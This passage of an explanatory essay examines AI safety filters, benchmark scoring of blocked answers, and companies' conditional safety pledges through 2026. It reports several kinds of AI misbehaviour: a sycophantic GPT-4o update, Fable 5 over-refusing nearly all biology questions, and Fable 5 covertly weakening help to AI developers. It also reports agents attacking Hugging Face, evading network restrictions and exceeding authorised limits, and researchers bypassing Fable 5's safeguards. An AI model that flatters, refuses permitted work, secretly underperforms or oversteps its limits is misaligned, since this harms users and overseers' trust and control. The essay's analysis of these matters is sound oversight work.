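In a hypothetical example, a model receives a million requests, 100 of them dangerous. Its developer replaces the filter and announces that the new one blocks 80% fewer harmless requests. Either of the new filters below would match that announcement.

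| Filter (invented numbers) | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,000 | 5 of 100 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Looser | 1,000 | 30 of 100 | 0.1% | 30% |
| Better | 1,000 | 5 of 100 | 0.1% | 5% |

Users would notice no difference between the looser filter and the better one unless they asked for something dangerous. The two differ only in their miss rate, the share of dangerous requests they let through. Companies find this harder to measure than the share of harmless requests they block, and have less reason to publish it. A fair test holds one of these error rates fixed and compares the other. In several experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold to block 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then compared how many attacks got through.

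They also report both kinds of error for four complete systems. To measure misses, they used paid testers who tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted a serious breach when a single method worked on more than five of the eight.

| Anthropic's classifier systems | Requests refused in normal use | Serious breaches per 100,000 attempts | Computing, relative to the older system |
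|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 0.073% | 1.87 | 100% |
| Single classifier that reads request and answer together | 0.038% | 0.89 | 150% |
| Cheap classifier first, expensive one when needed | 0.036% | 0.88 | 28% |
| Final version, January 2026 | 0.050% | 0.51 | 3.5% |

The final version beats the older system in every column, so it looks like a better filter, not just a looser one. But it refuses more requests and lets fewer attacks through than the version just above it, which could partly reflect a different threshold.

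False alarms fell by less than the headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper, but the older system refused only 0.073% in their own comparison, so the fall was about a third. The evidence that the final version is harder to breach is also thin. Testers found 13 serious breaches in 695,000 attempts on the older system and one in 198,000 on the final version. If the two were equally easy to breach and each attempt were independent, testers would still find one breach or none in the final version about 12% of the time. The saving in computing is much clearer. If the older system added roughly 24% to the computing needed to run a model, the final version would add less than 1%.

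Most of that saving comes from checking in two stages. The first is a detector that uses very little computing because it relies on signals the main model already produces as it writes. When an exchange looks suspicious, the detector passes it to a more accurate classifier instead of blocking it. The detector can have a very low threshold because a false alarm at this stage uses only a little extra computing and the user never notices it. In a month of trials, the system monitored real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second check.

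The low-compute detector also averages its readings over a short stretch of text, so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer. Uber's one-second delay was similarly meant to let brief false detections pass. But Cunningham and colleagues tested whether averaging made the detector miss more attacks, and found that it missed fewer when false alarms were held constant. They also found that the detector, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

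### OpenAI's over-flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. By the company's account, its expert testers had doubts about the update, but it released the update because users liked it. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also tended to reinforce their anger or doubts and encourage impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

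The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to training as an extra score. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main training score, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse. As in Rasmussen's account of accidents, several small changes weakened a protection that nobody had decided to remove.

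The update did well in standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but OpenAI had no launch test for it, and its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

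Like a short road test of an emergency brake, the user test could easily miss harm that was rare or slow to appear. People can tell at once whether they enjoy an answer, but not whether it will harm someone by encouraging their worst impulse. OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of the full release. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours. It promised to block future launches over such behaviour even when user tests looked good.

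OpenAI's account is good evidence of what happened because it doesn't flatter the company. It doesn't mention competitors, and the protection it describes was part of the training rather than a filter that had raised false alarms. OpenAI trusted a measure of user approval over a warning, which could happen at a company with no rivals.

### What reporters and a lawsuit describe

Press reports from 2025 relate more closely to the idea that safeguards make a product unattractive. That August, Reuters published details of an internal Meta document whose rules allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, but said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies and that it had removed them.

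Reuters also reported, citing two unnamed insiders, that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had complained to product managers that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on that claim. The document is established, but the complaint rests on those two sources. Even if both are accurate, that does not show the complaint led to the rules.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of new models from months to days, according to eight people familiar with the process. The newspaper linked the change to pressure to keep OpenAI's competitive edge. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Either explanation could account for the shorter testing, and telling them apart would require knowing whether the faster tests find as many problems as the slower ones did.

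In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California. They allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that the company compressed its safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch before a Google announcement. In October they added the claim that OpenAI had twice weakened its rules on conversations about self-harm, in 2024 and early 2025, to keep users engaged.

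OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its protections, in breach of its terms of use. It had separately acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The text of OpenAI's rules can show whether and when they changed, but the motive is harder to establish and was, at that stage, only alleged. A designer might adopt a rule that a chatbot should stay in the conversation to keep users engaged, or because a flat refusal may leave a distressed person alone.

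### A model released with a deliberately strict filter

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it accepted that the model's safeguards would raise many false alarms. It gave selected partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier blocked a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

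Anthropic set the threshold so low that the classifiers would block many requests it knew were probably harmless. It calls these requests a "safety margin" and made the margin much larger than for any earlier model. In biology and chemistry, it diverted most requests. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at the company, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic knew it would block some harmless requests at first and was working to improve this after the launch.

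The blocks were concentrated in certain subjects, which the 5% figure doesn't show. Vals AI, a company that tests models, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. A biologist could hardly use the model for work, even though a novelist might never have triggered the filter.

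Anthropic used such a broad filter partly out of caution and partly because it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly. It said later that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. A crude filter that blocked almost everything in a dangerous field was quicker to build than an accurate one, so in this case the pressure to launch led to more false alarms. Anthropic then had to improve the filter while customers were complaining about it.

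Anthropic wrote in its technical documentation that, as a safeguard, Fable 5 would give less effective help to people developing advanced AI models, without telling them. After an outcry, it agreed to make this limit visible. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes its statement to Wired: "We made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic kept the limit, though Willison thought it should be dropped. Users who can see the block can report a false alarm or turn to another model, instead of just concluding that the product is bad.

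### The suspension and a stricter classifier

Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

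The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic disputes how serious this was. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including some from rival companies, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration.

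Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. The government did not publish its reasoning with the order, so outsiders cannot easily judge the disagreement. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted its controls. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

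Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledged that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. In another post, Anthropic listed the kinds of cybersecurity work its classifiers should and should not block. It said they still blocked a large fraction of low-risk requests, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find, to let fewer dangerous ones through.

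If Anthropic is right about the Amazon report, the stricter classifier prevented little harm, since an attacker could have got the same help from another model, while programmers got more false alarms. A filter's strictness doesn't show whether it is good. Anthropic's choice is still understandable, because Fable 5 had been unavailable for almost three weeks and a longer suspension would surely have hurt the company more than the complaints did. The government had made missing a dangerous request harmful to the company, which gave it a reason to lower its threshold for flagging requests.

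### How Anthropic eased the filter

Anthropic relaxed the biology classifier in August and the cybersecurity classifier in September, when it released an updated model, Fable 5.1. Its announcements include figures for the requests it no longer blocks, but not for the harmful requests that the classifiers fail to block.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on blocked requests | Evidence on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
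| 1 July | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | More harmless coding requests blocked; no figure | Reported technique blocked in over 99% of cases |
| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology requests diverted | Tested on harmful and risky research requests; no figure |
| 1 September | Narrower cybersecurity classifier | About 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code | Internal and outside testing found no critical bypass; no miss rate |

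The biology change could well be a real improvement. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, specified harmless uses in detail, and retrained it. The original filter had diverted almost every biology question, including questions about lab results and school biology, so Anthropic could remove many false alarms without helping anyone build a weapon. Anthropic also checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on dangerous and ambiguous research, but that phrase could mean it misses 1% of such requests or 10%. The filter still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers gained little.

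The September figure is harder to interpret. The summary of Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes it as 60% fewer false positives, but the detailed passage describes it as 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. These quantities differ because some interventions correctly stop a dangerous request. A rule change also caused part of the fall. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for flaws in software, but not to write code that exploits them.

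Anthropic took finding flaws off the list of hazards, rather than improving detection or raising the threshold, so answering such a request no longer counts as a miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter made 100 interventions a day and 40 of them concerned finding flaws. Allowing that activity would reduce interventions by 40% even if the classifier's accuracy stayed the same.

The new rule may be the right one. Defenders need to find flaws to repair them, and Anthropic had argued in July that this work usually helps defenders more than attackers. But it had also said in July that it wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models could not. Anthropic does not mention that limit in its September announcement. The change is substantial, coming less than three months after the US government ordered the suspension over a report that the model could find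 flaws in software.

Customers' complaints played a part in the update, which Anthropic presents as a response to feedback on price, data storage and safeguards. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that directs customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released in the summer, also addressed some of the complaints about Fable 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another article in The Batch.

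Perla's remark is direct evidence that false alarms can send customers to a rival, though it comes from one businessman describing his own users. It does not show that Anthropic accepted more danger to keep customers. The company had promised at the June launch to narrow the filters as soon as it could, before the suspension and most of the complaints. Comparing the miss rates of the old and new classifiers on the same set of dangerous requests would do more to settle the question than any statement of motive.

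### How rankings count a blocked answer

Public rankings can make a strict filter look like a lack of ability. When Fable 5's classifiers block a test question, the evaluator can count it as a failure, accept a fallback (the answer from the model that takes over), or leave the question out.

Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a widely used index of model ability, accepted the fallback answers. Fable 5 came first in June with a score of 64.9, nearly 5 points ahead of any other company's best model. Claude Opus 4.8 supplied the answers on roughly 8% of the tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that other evaluators published results under more than one method.

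| Test of Fable 5 | Fallback answers accepted | Blocked questions counted as failures | Blocked questions left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 64.9 | – | – |
| Vals AI, overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% | – |
| Vals AI, graduate-level science questions | 93.18% | 55.56% | – |
| Agents' Last Exam, long practical tasks | 22.0% | – | 22.8% |

Vals AI's overall index barely changed because few of its questions concerned the blocked subjects. On the science questions, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th, though it had not become worse at science. On at least 37% of the questions, the classifier blocked Fable 5 and the older model then answered correctly.

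The method of scoring affects how much a developer could gain by loosening a filter. Suppose a filter blocks 8% of the questions in a test. The main model would have answered 70% of those correctly and the fallback model answers 60%, both invented figures. With fallback, the filter costs the developer

8% × (70% − 60%) = 0.8 points.

If the blocked questions count as failures, it costs

8% × 70% = 5.6 points.

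Accepting fallback answers therefore removes most of the penalty for a strict filter. But it helps only developers with a second model nearly as good as the first, and it counts the second model's answers toward the first model's score. Leaving out the blocked questions avoids that, but the score then covers only subjects the filter allows. Customers might reasonably want to see more than one of these figures. None of them counts the dangerous requests a filter fails to block, because tests of ability don't reward a model for refusing such requests. A developer could therefore gain points by switching off the filter, without losing any for the dangerous requests the model then answered.

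In its comparisons for Fable 5.1, Anthropic scored tasks interrupted by safeguards in more than one way. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, these tasks scored zero for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. On AutomationBench, which tests business tasks, they scored zero only for Fable 5. In the remaining tests, a fallback model completed them. The difference in scoring may therefore account for part of Fable 5.1's lead over Fable 5 on AutomationBench (31.4% against 17.1%).

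A filter's side effects can also affect a model's ranking. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their requests and the answers for 30 days so that it could detect attacks spread over many conversations. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on the model because the data retention would have exposed its secret questions.

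In mid-June Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as its fallback, first in a revised index even though access to the model was suspended. By September, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* gave 53 points to Fable 5.1, labelled "Default Fallback", and 51 to Opus 5, which had no such label. These scores come from later versions of the index, so the fall from 64.9 does not mean that the models got worse.

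The entry for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in late September, is labelled "max with fallback". "Max" is the setting in which the model spends the most effort on each question. "With fallback" presumably means, as it does for Fable 5, that another model's answers count towards the score whenever a safeguard blocks Opus 5.5. The label does not show how many answers came from the other model, so readers cannot tell how much the safeguards affected the result.

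## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Outsiders cannot tell how much competition influenced Anthropic's decision to narrow its filters. AI companies have been more open about the trade-off between safety and competitiveness for larger dangers. Several publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards the company applies at each level of dangerous capability. These frameworks cover catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and some let the company apply weaker safeguards if its competitors do.

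### OpenAI's exception

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of such harm. For a model with "Critical" capability, it promises safeguards during development as well.

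The April 2025 version added an exception. OpenAI may lower its requirements in one of these areas if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also:

- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledge the change publicly;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

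In its announcement, OpenAI shortened this to "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line. The conditions make the exception narrower than the line suggests. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 80 on some invented scale and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards of 40. OpenAI could lower its own to 41 but no further. If the rival later dropped to 20, OpenAI could drop to 21. The exception never lets OpenAI become the least careful developer, but it does let OpenAI's safeguards fall as that developer's fall.

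Loosening a safeguard adds less to the overall risk when attackers could easily use the rival's model instead. Suppose 100 people want dangerous help and OpenAI's safeguards would stop them all. If 90 of them could get the same help from the rival, dropping the safeguards raises the number who succeed from 90 to at most 100. If only 30 could, perhaps because the rival's model is weaker or harder to get, the number could rise from 30 to 100. Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5, saying that other companies' models could find the same software flaws.

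OpenAI also takes rivals into account in a less visible way. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses whether the safeguards for each planned release are sufficient, and one factor is the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI attaches none of the exception's conditions to this step, so the committee could accept a weaker safeguard because similar models are already available, and OpenAI would not have to announce the change. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases.

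Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked another company, so the exception may change.

### Anthropic's conditional pledge

Anthropic used to make stronger safety commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below an acceptable level. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original policy required a pause if the safeguards were not ready in time, regardless of what competitors did.

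Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended that unconditional pledge. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. The recommendations for the industry are stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

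It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Anthropic defined this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It no longer has to wait if it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

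Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The pressure to skip precautions is greatest in such a race, and close races with a careless competitor may well be the norm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of an article hostile to him.

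Uncertainty also has opposite effects at the two companies. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only after confirming that a rival's are weak, so they stay in place if it is unsure. Anthropic has to delay only if it has strong evidence about its rivals, so it may continue if it is unsure. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
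|---|---|---|
| Earlier promise | From 2023, release only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower | Train or deploy no dangerous model without adequate safeguards |
| Present promise | Adequate safeguards for High and Critical models, with an exception | Its own plans regardless of rivals, and delay in two situations |
| What triggers the condition | A rival has a comparable system with weaker safeguards | Rivals are clearly behind, or are all demonstrably safe |
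| Who decides | Executives, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust |

The last entry reflects a check that Anthropic added in version 3.0. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that other companies' models pose anyway, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve it. Anthropic must also report how the comparison with competitors affected its assessment.

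Later revisions did not restore the old pledge. In version 3.1, from April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). In version 3.4, from July, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations its promises do not cover, which is a non-binding statement of intent. In November it was considering another update, to preserve human control over the development of its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

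By February 2025, Google DeepMind and Meta had both tied their safety frameworks to other developers' actions. Google DeepMind recommended its safeguards to all developers and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta reserved its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under that definition, a model that adds nothing to what competitors already offer could fall below the threshold, so Meta had little need for a separate exception for rivals.

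### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the forefront of the field, and with it much of its influence. Anthropic acknowledged in February that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

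The claim that others would carry on is not enough to support the argument. Suppose a careful developer's models have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and those of its two rivals have a 3% chance each, for a total of about 7%. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 6%. Stopping makes the world less safe only if it raises the rivals' combined risk by more than one percentage point. Such a rise cannot be assumed, because fewer competitors often meant less risk in the race models described earlier.

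Anthropic believes that its presence makes other companies more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" and describes one way it works. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He adds that this works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

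His account is plausible, but he does not say how many practices spread this way. He also heads a company that benefits if people accept that it should stay in the lead.

A conditional promise can also be more honest than an unconditional one. If a company would abandon an unconditional promise as soon as it fell behind, people who relied on that promise would be worse off than if they had known its limits. And a promise to match careful rivals gives those rivals a reason to be careful, if they believe it.

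### Objections to conditional promises

When companies' safety promises depend on one another, they can all keep them while nobody is safe, because each can point to a competitor that has not shown its precautions to be adequate. Anthropic's promise to match safe competitors is especially easy to escape in this way. It applies only if there is strong evidence that all of them have adequate precautions, so one secretive or careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence (an invented figure), all four would do so only about 41% of the time.

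The company also judges for itself whether the condition applies, starting with whether its model is dangerous enough to count. Anthropic's measure of faster AI progress, for example, leaves considerable room for judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the research organisation METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

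On 10 November Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met a related threshold, for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner thinks both statements can be true. But a duty to delay would also depend on a judgement about how close Anthropic's competitors are, and outsiders would have even less evidence for that.

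Critics also object that a pledge that weakens under competition fails in the circumstances it was made for. A developer with no close rival can wait without falling behind, so it barely needs a pledge. The timing of Anthropic's change gives this objection some force. Two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have required the company to make a documented case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals.

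Anthropic may have dropped demanding promises when it did because they were about to take effect, or it may have recognised only then that it could not keep them alone. It still wrote a sabotage risk report for its newest model, which counts somewhat against the less charitable explanation.

Amodei's final assurance is that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks it can be, or why he would find out in time if he were wrong.

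Evidence could settle some of this disagreement. Researchers can send the same dangerous requests to several companies' models to see whether attackers could switch to another one, and whether the company asking for leeway has better safeguards. They can also check whether rivals continue when one developer pauses, though they would need to know about training as well as product launches. It is harder to show that a careful company's influence makes the others safer, because companies may adopt the same practice at about the same time for their own reasons. The argument that a developer should never stop alone depends heavily on what would happen if the leading developer stopped for years, which researchers cannot test in advance.

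### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, compares companies' safety practices in its AI Safety Index. The July 2026 edition covered nine companies, none of which received a grade above C+, and found that four had weakened earlier pledges. For previous editions, a panel of outside experts set the grades using evidence the institute had gathered.

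The finding about pledges is probably more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare two versions of a published policy, while a grade depends on how the experts weigh very different practices. But replacing an unconditional promise with a conditional one weakens it even if the company has good reasons, so the count shows that weakening is common among these companies, not that competition caused it.

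The institute is also a campaigner, and on 18 November it published a statement condemning Anthropic for pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and calling for limits on the company's political influence. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, lists the psychologist Steven Pinker and a co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI among the signatories. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI was its competitive advantage.

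Amodei gave a general answer to such criticism in his essay at the end of that month. He wrote that Anthropic has made many mistakes but has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

### Who held back in 2026

Competition did not prevent all restraint in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work that year, though different events led to their decisions.

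| Date in 2026 | What the company held back | Stated or apparent trigger |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: some training of its latest models, for two weeks | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| August | Anthropic: its riskier training environments, for several weeks | Followed its disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during tests |
| September | OpenAI: further training and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent got around network restrictions during training |
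| September | OpenAI: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests |
| November | Anthropic: initial training of its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

The companies announced the pauses themselves, while the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Accounts of OpenAI's September pause differ, since the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

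Most of these decisions followed a visible failure. A company whose agents have just attacked someone else's computers has good reason to stop and repair its controls even if it cares only about its own interests. OpenAI's pauses therefore show that it would accept a delay after an incident, but they are weaker evidence that it would accept one to prevent a danger that had not yet caused a visible failure.

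In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, his two main reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to develop their successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what poorly controlled agents might do. He wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate, with limited exemptions from competition law if necessary, and governments to seek an agreement with China.

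OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The support did not obviously slow releases. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Techkoll reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November. Release dates are a crude measure, because a company may have trained a model months before launching it and could be slowing work on its next one out of public view.

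Anthropic's delay in training its next model is the best evidence that a company will sometimes slow down without an incident and without waiting for its rivals. The company moved the start of initial training from November to January and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said the delay had helped Anthropic move more people to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued.

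Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. It is less substantial beside Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR estimated that scores for the company's models had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks of a year, the average for that year would still be

1.9 × 46/52 ≈ 1.7 times the earlier rate.

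Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations were enough to reach a dangerous level, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would add only 84 days in total. The actual delay might be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

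In the same essay, Amodei proposed that the law should require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, which he described as an experiment that the company may extend. Part of the difference may therefore be caution about an untried procedure. The rest suggests how much longer Anthropic would be willing to wait if its competitors had to wait too.

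## Safeguards inside a company

A company can make its own safety features harder to weaken without waiting for its competitors to do the same. In the earlier example of the noisy emergency brake, the decision began with complaints, followed by a target, a proposed delay, a road test and an approval. Most internal safeguards interrupt only one of these steps, so a company needs several.

### Fewer false alarms and a record of the benefits

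Reducing false alarms removes the complaints that start the process. With the invented costs used earlier, the maker counts each needless stop as 5 and the harm the brake prevents as 190 per million miles. Once needless stops fall below 38 per million miles, or about one every 26,000 miles, even a manager who thinks only of the company's profits would want to keep the brake on.

Better detection takes time. Anthropic needed about two months to narrow Fable 5's biology filter, and customers complained in the meantime. A team under pressure can also reduce false alarms by accepting more misses, then call the result an improvement.

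Silent running, in which the software logs when it would act but takes no action, helps to expose that kind of trade-off. A developer can use it to test a proposed change while the existing feature continues to protect people.

The one-second delay in the earlier example would prevent most needless stops but also half of the correct ones, and a short road test would probably not reveal the loss. Suppose the delayed version ran silently for a million miles in customers' cars, with the immediate brake still working. Before approving the change, the manager would see from the log that the delayed version would have avoided about 900 needless stops but failed to prevent a collision in nearly five emergencies. The test would not have put anyone at extra risk.

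Someone still has to review the recordings and judge which hazards were real. The log also can't show how other drivers would have reacted if the car had stopped. And a company could misuse the method by setting an existing brake to only record when it would have stopped the car, which would remove the protection it provided.

### Proving the replacement first

A rule that no safety feature may be switched off until its replacement works would stop many proposals before road testing. ATG broke this principle when it switched off Volvo's City Safety. The NTSB found that ATG had not replaced all of the system's capabilities, which left the operator to make up for the missing ones.

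ATG had reasons to doubt that the operator could reliably catch the software's failures. Research cited by the NTSB shows that people are poor at monitoring automation and are more likely to miss a failure when failures are rare. Improving the software could therefore have made the operator a weaker safeguard.

The company also had its own evidence that operators could be distracted. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, even though supervisors rarely checked the recordings from inside the cars. Earlier on the night of the crash, the operator had passed the same stretch of N. Mill Avenue while looking down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The company could easily have tested whether a lone operator was an adequate replacement by reviewing a sample of recordings.

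The rule fails if people accept a replacement that is documented but not in place, or if another team later removes the replacement. ATG removed the second operator weeks before its engineers turned off hard braking, and each change made the other more dangerous. To prevent this, a company needs a list of which safeguards depend on which others.

### Targets that count both kinds of error

One-sided targets can change how the people responsible for safety behave. An article on HackerNoon describes a safety driver at a self-driving truck company who thought he was helping his employer by leaving a faulty truck in control when no other traffic was at risk. Miles per disengagement rose, and the company then rethought how it measured progress.

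Adding missed emergencies to the target removes this incentive, but real emergencies are too rare to count every month, so a developer can stage them on a closed track. In 200 staged emergencies, the original brake in the example would respond in time about 190 times and the delayed one about 95 times. A fair target would reward fewer needless stops only if the number of timely responses did not fall.

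Engineers might then tune the brake to recognise the test dummy, so someone outside the team should choose the tests and change them regularly.

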